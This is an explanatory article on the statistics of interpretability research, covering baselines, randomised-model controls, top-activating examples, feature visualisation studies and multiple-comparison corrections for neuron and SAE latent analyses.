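# Case Studies and Baseline Comparisons as Evidence About the Internals of Machine Learning Models

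## What counts as evidence about a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained machine learning model between its input and its output. Researchers can read every number in the model, but very few mean anything on their own, so claims about the model's internals rest on indirect evidence, such as a striking picture, a worked account of how the model handled one prompt, or a match between the model's numbers and a rule that people already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists cherry-picking and missing baselines among the faults of current practice. Researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures, and they often claim that a method reveals something without trying an obvious alternative, such as random activations, on the same task. In both cases, readers can't tell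 what the result would have looked like if the claim were false.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say, or a list for each *token*, a word or piece of a word) and passes it through a series of *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer produces on a given input are its *activations*, and a single coordinate of that list is a *unit*, or neuron. In the simplest kind of layer, a unit's activation is

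a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, b is a constant and the w's are the *weights*. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input.

Many units in a neural network respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so much current work has moved from interpreting single units to looking for concepts along *directions*. A direction is a weighted sum of unit activations, with a fixed coefficient for each unit. A single unit is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer has a limited number of units but an unlimited number of directions, so researchers have many more places to look for a concept.

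Most current language models are *transformers*. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

Before training, a program fills the weights with random numbers. Training then repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and shifts each weight slightly to reduce them. Whatever the network has learned lies in the change from the random weights to the final ones. But a network with random weights already has the same layers and connections as the trained one, and its activations depend on the input and preserve much of its structure. A pattern in a trained network may therefore come from training, from the architecture or from the input, and a researcher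 often can't tell which by looking at the trained network alone.

### The tools

Five tools supply most of the evidence.

- A *saliency map* is a picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter most to the output, usually by calculating how much the output would change if each part changed slightly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, from which a viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears.
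- A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, and researchers treat it as a candidate concept.
- A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections to which a researcher attributes one behaviour, for instance the completion of a repeated phrase.
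- An *intervention* changes an activation, by deleting it (ablation) or by copying it in from another input (patching), and the researcher observes what happens to the output.

Interventions give causal evidence, which saliency maps and probes do not. They still need a baseline, because deleting almost any part of a working model may do some damage.

### How far an observation supports a claim

An observation supports a claim only so far as it would be less expected were the claim false. The usual way to write this is as a likelihood ratio:

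ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the claim is false)

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds of the claim. A ratio well above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the murder mystery example on the reference page *likelihood ratio*, one suspect would have used a knife with probability 25% and another with probability 5%, so finding a knife multiplies the odds that the first suspect is guilty rather than the second by five.

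Suppose a method draws a clear, nameable picture for 90 of every 100 units that carry a learned concept, and for 85 of every 100 units in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher gets a clear picture from one unit and offers it as evidence that the unit carries a concept. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who began at even odds should move from 50% to only a little over 51%. If the control figure had been 5 in 100, the ratio would have been 18 and the same person should have moved to about 95%. Readers usually see only the 90 in 100 figure, which is the same in both cases.

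The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the unit at random. A researcher who looked through a hundred units and printed the clearest picture would have found a clear one either way, so the ratio drops to about 1.

Philosophers and statisticians call the rule behind this the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views on which inductive logicians and statisticians should deal only in such comparisons, and only when the likelihoods are objective. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, a 2014 post, disputes the law as an account of evidence and notes that its defenders tend to confine it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result.

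That restriction matters here because "the claim is false" is rarely a simple hypothesis when the claim is about a network. "This unit detects curves" could be false because the method draws curves whatever the unit does, because the unit responds to a much wider class of shapes, or because the curves were already in the input. The observation has a different probability in each case, so in practice nobody can compute a single ratio for the claim. A researcher can instead name one way the claim might be false, build or find a case where it is false in that way, and count how often the same observation turns up.

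The ratio must also apply to the claim the researcher makes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim as one of the field's failures. Its example is a researcher who uses a probe to read a concept from a model's activations, then reports the result as evidence that the network computes the concept. A probe's success may be strong evidence that the information is present but very weak evidence that the model uses it.

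### Four comparisons

Papers use the word "baseline" for several comparisons that answer different questions.

A *null model* is a system built to lack the claimed property, used to check whether the result could arise without it. The researcher runs the same full analysis on it as on the real model, and any sign of the property is a false positive. The most common null model is the *randomised model*, a network of the same architecture with random numbers for some or all of its weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other ways to make one: re-randomising a single block of layers, applying a random rotation to a set of activations, or taking a checkpoint from partway through training. Full randomisation tests whether a result needs training at all, whereas a half-trained checkpoint tests whether it needs the later part of training. A researcher can also keep the model unchanged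 and remove the property from the labels, as in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), where a direction derived from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect under study.

Passing such a test is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. It rules out only one way an explanation can be wrong. Several incompatible explanations may all fail on the random network and fit the trained one equally well. Each then lacks *identifiability*, meaning that the observations do not single it out.

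Comparing a tool with a *simpler method* tests whether the tool adds anything. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers choose these baselines before applying the method of interest, and suggest random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), individual units, and supervised probes where labels exist. Random directions are a null model rather than a simpler method. The other three may find something real, and if they do as well as an elaborate new method, the finding still stands but is no longer a reason to use the new method. Conversely, a tool may beat every alternative on a measure that a random network would also satisfy.

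A *base rate* is the frequency of a result across all the candidates, before anyone picks one out. When a network is claimed to contain "feature-selective" neurons, which respond mainly to a single kind of thing, Leavitt and Morcos ask how many such neurons chance alone would produce and whether merely exceeding that number would mean much. For interventions, the base rate is the damage caused by deleting any set of components of the same size as the targeted set. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes this comparison as "recommended and common practice" and averages over ten random sets for each targeted deletion. The random sets may include some of the targeted components, which, if anything, makes the comparison slightly harder to pass. Although the practice is common in one line of work, Barez and colleagues complain about missing baselines, so habits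 probably differ a good deal from one method to another.

The fourth comparison, the *positive control*, concerns the top of the ratio, where the other three mostly concern the bottom. It asks whether the method finds a mechanism that the researcher knows to be there. A method that never reports anything will pass every null test, so a failure to find a mechanism means little until the method has found one somewhere. With ordinary trained networks nobody has the answer key. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gets round this by starting from explicit programs:

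1. Several different programs for the same task come first, in a form that a person can read and check for differences.
2. A compiler called Tracr turns a program into the weights of a transformer.
3. A new network starts from random weights, with at least as many layers and attention heads as the compiled one. The training objective rewards it for carrying out the same computation internally, as well as for giving the right outputs.

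The resulting networks have between 2 and 6 layers and vary widely in width, and the researchers know in advance which of them share a mechanism. These networks are small, and their mechanisms were put there deliberately. Success on them shows that a method can work, but this positive control leaves open whether the method also works on a mechanism that ordinary training produced in a far larger model.

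### What a case study can show without a baseline

A *case study* is a detailed account of one unit, circuit, prompt or model, chosen by the researcher. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is a collection of case studies of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works in a variety of contexts. A case study can show that something occurs at least once (an *existence claim*). Showing that it usually occurs, or that the model relies on it across a whole class of inputs (a *general claim*), requires a count over cases that the researcher did not pick for their appeal.

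Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, make the best case for relying on a single striking observation. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he had found something real, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. The pattern was too complex to be noise, and it didn't look like an instrument artifact such as lens flare. They call this the "signal of structure". They think the weights linking curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, have it too, and that something is plainly there even if people disagree about how to interpret it. In terms of the ratio, such a pattern is so unlikely to appear by accident that nobody needs to measure the probability.

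The argument depends on the pattern having no other source. Olah and Jermyn themselves note an exception: some saliency maps look highly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original image, so their appearance provides little evidence about the network.

Olah and Jermyn also distrust the remedy, because a researcher can measure a metric carefully, with error bars, and never establish that it tracks the property of interest. In one example from their own group, summary statistics made a change to the training of dictionaries (the kind that SAEs use) look promising, until somebody inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. A baseline comparison is only as good as the metric it uses, and looking at cases is one way to find out that the metric is bad.

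A case study can also suggest a hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition in that role, but object when the work stops there. They show how to continue by rewriting one hypothesis several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function cannot be false, because nobody can say what it rules out. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is falsifiable, but it only predicts that such neurons exist, and they might well exist in a network that doesn't need them. A better version predicts that deleting selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. Leavitt and Morcos also give a rival hypothesis to test it against, that the network relies on directions spread over many units. If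 so, deleting a curve-selective direction should lower accuracy more than deleting any single curve-selective neuron.

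## Judging a neuron or feature by its strongest examples

The simplest case study of a unit starts from the inputs that activate it most. A researcher:

1. runs a large dataset through the network and records the unit's activation on every input,
2. sorts the inputs by that activation,
3. reads the top ten or twenty,
4. names what they have in common and takes that as the concept the unit detects.

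The same steps work for a direction or an SAE latent (which many papers call a feature), since each also gives one number per input. With language models, researchers often rank single tokens instead of whole sentences. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly across about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text, and describes this as the standard way to inspect latents without a language model's help. Of 131,072 latents, 99% received a label, and the rest had never activated. Any latent that activates on a few different tokens gets a label, so a label is not evidence that the latent has a meaning.

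When a language model writes the description, it usually works from similar material. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one such method, MaxAct*, which saves the 1,000 strongest examples for each latent and draws 15 of them at random. These examples reach further down the ranking than a top ten, but in a dataset of millions of tokens they are still at the extreme end.

### One neuron, three readings

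The best-known test of the procedure is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). It applied the procedure to BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each sentence into 768 numbers at its final layer. The test used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

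On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event: a football club's talks about a new stadium, a pilot ramming a German bomber, a record contract for the band Queen. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but that label would not have fit the other two.

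To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or a random draw. Any shared property counted as a pattern, whether a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

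| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

These figures support the claim that BERT arranges sentences so that the extremes of a direction share something, since comparing neurons with the random draws gives a likelihood ratio of 80/14, or nearly 6. But they give little support to the claim that a neuron encodes a concept in a way that an arbitrary mixture of neurons does not, because the comparison with random directions gives a ratio of 80/82, or about 1. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the 2021 paper gives no confidence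 intervals. With 20 successes in 25, a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 91%, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between neurons and random directions.

However, a random direction in a trained network still mixes units that training has shaped. The control therefore tests whether single neurons are special, but it provides little evidence about whether BERT has learned the topics that annotators saw.

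Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences from Quora therefore come from a different region than its top sentences from the novels.

Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out along a direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the topic doesn't become more common along it. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a neuron's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched better for neurons that annotators had found meaningful than for the others (an overlap score of 0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004), although the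 difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four datasets taken separately.

The last cause is that some annotators saw patterns far more readily than others. Individual annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

A few outlier sentences also appear on many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

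They still found evidence that BERT has some meaningful directions. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a given word's frequency steadily rose or fell across the bands. For 1.9% of neuron and word pairs, it did so in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in a single dataset 1.7% of the time, and in all four far more rarely. This evidence comes from the whole range of activations, and a list of the top ten examples leaves out most of that range.

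### What a striking picture leads people to assume

Leavitt and Morcos had warned a year earlier that visualising a single neuron encourages people to assume that the picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, and that the whole network behaves like the neuron.

An example from Huszár (2017), which they retell, shows how a picture can misrepresent a neuron. Imagine a neuron that responds to random noise, the kind that looks like static on a television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square. The reason is a peculiarity of high dimensions. Take an image made of n numbers, each of which departs from mid-grey by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The single most probable image is uniform grey, since any departure makes the image less probable. Yet nearly all noise images lie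 at a distance of about

σ√n

from grey. For a colour image 224 pixels square, n is 150,528 and the distance is about 388σ. If the neuron's activation rises with the probability of an image under this noise distribution, the search climbs to a grey square that looks like none of the images the neuron responds to in practice.

A network can also contain a neuron that tracks a concept but isn't needed to detect it. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text, and the unit became an influential example of a readable neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it in 2019 and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, presumably because other units carried the same information. The label "sentiment neuron" may have accurately described what activated the unit without explaining much about how the network handled sentiment.

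Leavitt and Morcos cite the opposite result from Dalvi and colleagues (2019), in which deleting units selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that because the network was trained with the unit in place, deleting it can't show whether a network has to develop units of that kind. In a separate study, they trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to some classes of image more than others. The penalty generally did little harm to the classifiers' performance, and some improved.

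### Synthetic images against photographs

With image models, researchers can generate a strong example instead of searching a dataset for one. They start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise a unit's activation, which produces a synthetic picture called a *feature visualisation*. This appears to solve the problem of neuron 221, since no dataset limits what the picture can contain, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still makes this argument. The method may also help separate possible causes of activation that usually appear together in photographs. For example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with its face, so photographs alone may not reveal which of them a unit responds to. But the basic procedure produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints to make them look natural, and these constraints may affect what the images show.

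Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the synthetic pictures with a simple baseline, photographs that strongly activate the same unit of InceptionV1. Participants saw some pictures that activated the unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no reference pictures. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic pictures and 91% for photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

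Published feature visualisations often show units chosen for being easy to interpret, so in the same study Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked units with random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict activations, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic pictures are better for isolating causes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different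 place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Crowdworkers who had seen synthetic pictures were right about 68% of the time, compared with 66 to 67% for those who had seen photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% for those who had seen no reference pictures. People could evidently guess a good deal from the test photograph alone, so only about 8 of the 18 percentage points above chance can be attributed to the synthetic pictures.

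Both experiments used test images from the extremes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, first did the same for 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 participants, and found accuracies of about 80% with photographs as references. Then, for two of the models, they kept the reference pictures but drew the test images from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further as the test images became more ordinary. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, so the less extreme images didn't seem to belong to a separate kind of behaviour. Units that were easier to predict at the extremes were not reliably easier elsewhere.

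Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, saw the same decline after replacing the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity. The measure was only a rough substitute for people and agreed with them best in a network's early layers. But it is cheaper than testing people, and Klindt and colleagues estimated that the 2023 human experiments cost $12,000.

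### Precision and recall

To illustrate the decline away from the top, suppose a dataset has a million tokens, a unit is active on 10,000 of them, and the 20 strongest activations all come from articles about cricket. The full count might look like this.

| | About cricket | Not about cricket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Unit inactive | 1,500 | 988,500 | 990,000 |
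| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the unit is a cricket detector, its *precision* is the share of its activations that are about cricket, and its *recall* is the share of cricket tokens that activate it:

precision = 500 / 10,000 = 5%

recall = 500 / 2,000 = 25%

All of the top 20 tokens are about cricket, but they are only 0.2% of the tokens on which the unit is active. Cricket makes up 5% of the unit's active tokens, compared with 0.2% of the dataset. The label "the cricket neuron" would still be wrong for 95% of the unit's activations, and the unit is inactive on three quarters of the cricket tokens.

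Papers in this literature sometimes swap the terms "precision" and "recall". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as the predictor of the unit, so its "recall" is what the cricket example calls precision. The paper shows that the most common human evaluation, in which people judge whether a label fits the top inputs, measures only this quantity.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit all three images that activate the unit, so a check confined to those images can't distinguish them. Checking only whether every image that fits the label activates the unit can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", because both pass. A measure therefore has to count both kinds of error. One such measure divides the number of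 images that fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either, giving 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making the labels deliberately too narrow or too broad and seeing whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. This requires little beyond more reading, provided the datasets differ. A failure can be hard to interpret, though, because a direction may have a stable meaning within one kind of text and none outside it. A label that holds for Quora but fails for novels might be correct but narrow. And if the cricket unit's strongest examples were about cricket in every dataset, it would pass this test even with its precision still at 5%.

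To catch that, a researcher has to sample inputs from the whole range of activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did so for 200 randomly chosen neurons from two image classifiers, with descriptions from five automatic methods. They scored each description by the correlation, across a whole set of test images, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept, so a perfect match would score 1.

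Doing this in full would cost about $600 for each description, because people would have to label every image. A random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare concepts altogether. Oikarinen and colleagues instead sampled more heavily from images that seemed likely to affect the score, based on the neuron's activation and an image model's guess about the concept. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of being selected. Together with a better way of combining the raters' answers, this cut the cost of 1,000 evaluations from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

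The descriptions did poorly, with the five methods scoring between 0.12 and 0.19 when averaged over the two classifiers. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Newer methods that use large language models did no better than some simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that focusing on the top images makes descriptions too specific.

The scores probably understate how good the descriptions are. Raters made errors about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A yes-or-no concept also can't track every gradation of a neuron's activation. But scoring single-concept descriptions automatically, without human raters, also produced low scores, with a best average of 0.24 for one classifier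 and 0.30 for the other.

A third remedy is to collect examples of the concept and count how many leave the unit inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this for SAE latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, without first writing a description of the latent. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new texts that also activated the latent. They call this share, which is a form of recall, the latent's *sensitivity*.

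Most of the latents tested in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, did well. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the generated texts does not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

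The 6% covers only the latents that passed a filter. Tian and colleagues left out latents that activated too rarely or that stopped responding when they shortened the texts, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. They note that the filter may favour simpler latents. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, so the problem may grow as researchers build larger ones.

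One known cause is that a general latent, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a similar effect in short phrases, where adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that the noun alone activated. Someone who reads only the active examples of a "mathematics" latent would have no reason to suspect that algebra examples were missing.

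How well a unit's strongest examples describe it may also depend on its layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2023 study by Foote and colleagues, who turned each neuron's strongest examples into a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs' precision and recall were high in early layers and gradually declined in later ones.

### Top examples as a source of hypotheses

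Top examples are still useful, because nobody can label a whole dataset for every concept that a unit might detect, and a top-ten list narrows the possibilities to a few within minutes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the resulting descriptions as candidates that researchers still have to validate, which is close to the role that Leavitt and Morcos give to intuition.

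A label that fits only a unit's strongest activations may still describe its most influential behaviour, because strong activations usually affect later layers more than weak ones do. But thousands of weak activations could have a larger combined effect than a few strong ones, and only interventions can show which is the case for a given unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues expect descriptions based on top inputs to suit SAE latents better than neurons, because a latent more often responds to a single thing. The sensitivity results partly support this. High automatic scores alone cannot establish it, however, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

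A label becomes evidence when researchers use it to make a prediction about inputs that did not suggest it. This is especially necessary when they found the unit by searching through thousands. If neuron 221 responds to song titles, Wikipedia sentences about songs should rank near the top of its Wikipedia list. Wikipedia has plenty of those, but the list had sentences about a football stadium and a German bomber instead.

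## How often a match arises by chance

A search through thousands of units will turn up an impressive match to a concept even if none of them represents it. The quality of the best accidental match depends mainly on the number of units and the number of examples, and a researcher can estimate it before starting the search. The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from brain imaging.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

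In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. Throughout, the scanner recorded a signal in thousands of small blocks called voxels. In a living brain, this signal follows blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity.

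Bennett and colleagues tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels was higher during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a looser corrected threshold of 0.25.

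With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, chance would produce about 8 active voxels on average. Sixteen is twice that, but noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, partly because standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to come in groups. This also weakens the informal safeguard, used by many researchers, of ignoring any active voxel without active neighbours. In a longer journal article, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which pure noise almost always produced "activity" that passed a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster size of ten voxels.

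The mistake was common. In 2008, 26% of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* did not correct for multiple comparisons, and neither did 33 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which several components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. The comparison is imperfect because a random BERT still receives the words of the review, while the salmon's brain could not receive any information from the photographs. Some of the correlations in BERT may therefore be real.

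### The best of 70,000 latents

The same arithmetic applies to an SAE. Consider a hypothetical SAE with 70,000 latents whose activations are independent random noise. A researcher labels n texts as sarcastic or sincere and calculates each latent's correlation with the label.

1. The correlation of any one noise latent is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
2. The expected number of latents more than z standard deviations from 0 is 70,000 × 2(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
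3. The largest correlation will usually be near the point where this expected number equals 1, which is at z ≈ 4.3.
4. The largest correlation, ignoring its sign, is therefore about 4.3/√n.

The largest correlation expected by chance among 70,000 latents is about 0.4 for 100 texts and 0.14 for 1,000. A single latent picked in advance would exceed 0.2 on 100 texts only about 5% of the time, so a correlation of 0.4 would look like overwhelming evidence to anyone who didn't know it was the highest of 70,000.

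Adding labelled texts lowers the largest chance correlation much more than reducing the number of candidate latents does. On 1,000 texts, going from 70,000 latents to 7 million would raise it only from 0.14 to 0.17. Using ten times as many texts would shrink it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Real latents are inactive on most inputs, so the normal approximation fits them less well, but their chance matches can be even more persuasive. Suppose each latent is active on 16 of the 100 texts, and a coin flip decides each label. The chance that all 16 texts are labelled sarcastic is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. A dictionary of 70,000 such latents would contain, on average, about one that was active only on "sarcastic" texts, and the researcher could read every text that activated it without finding a counterexample.

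### Three ways to allow for the search

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive in the whole search. To keep that rate below 5% across 70,000 latents, each latent has to reach p < 0.05/70,000, or about 0.0000007. On 1,000 texts, this requires a correlation of about 0.16. Such a strict threshold misses some real correlations, and a latent with a true correlation of 0.15 would fail more than half the time.

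A researcher who wants a list of promising latents may be able to tolerate a few errors. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the latents selected. The usual way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value and q is the share of errors the researcher will accept. The researcher then keeps the first k latents. Suppose 700 of the 70,000 latents have p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance would produce about 70 of these, so roughly a tenth of the list is false, and the procedure accepts the list at q = 0.1.

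Another way to account for the search is a *held-out test*, in which the researcher chooses a latent on one half of the data and scores it on the other. With 1,000 texts, the best of the 70,000 noise latents would have a correlation of about 0.19 on the 500 used for selection. Because the labels of the other 500 played no part in the choice, that latent's correlation on them would be between −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases.

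The held-out score also gives a fairer estimate of how strong a real effect is. A search tends to pick units whose scores were raised by noise, so even a unit that tracks the concept will tend to score higher on the data used to select it than on new data. Bonferroni and false discovery rate corrections change which units pass but don't adjust these inflated scores. If a researcher looks at the held-out result and then goes back to choose another unit, that half of the data has become part of the selection process and no longer counts as held out.

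In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) combined these methods, selecting latents on 7,063 prompts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and keeping 1,755 other prompts for evaluation. Their results show that a latent can pass a corrected test and still matter little to the output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", deleting the top-ranked latent hardly changed the model's probability for "Turkish", while deleting the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but across their experiments, latents selected by correlation also had smaller average effects on held-out prompts than latents selected by their estimated effect on the output.

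### Why correlated units make this harder

All three methods are harder to apply or interpret when units are correlated, as they usually are. Suppose the 70,000 latents were really 7,000 groups of ten identical copies. Bonferroni would divide the threshold by 70,000 although there were only 7,000 distinct tests, so the threshold would be ten times too strict. According to Bennett and colleagues, this is why many researchers consider Bonferroni too conservative for brain scans.

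The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. With groups of ten identical latents, false positives would occur ten at a time, so one experiment might produce none and the next several dozen. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation.

One alternative is to build a synthetic copy of each latent, called a *knockoff*, that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. The method selects a latent only if a classifier gives it sufficiently more weight than its knockoff. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected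 129 latents as related to sentiment.

The other 75% are not necessarily noise, though Enkhbayar describes them that way. A latent can miss the cutoff because its signal is weak, or because the classifier gave the weight to a correlated latent instead. The 10% guarantee is also only approximate here, since it assumes the latents are normally distributed, which isn't true of latents that are exactly zero on many inputs.

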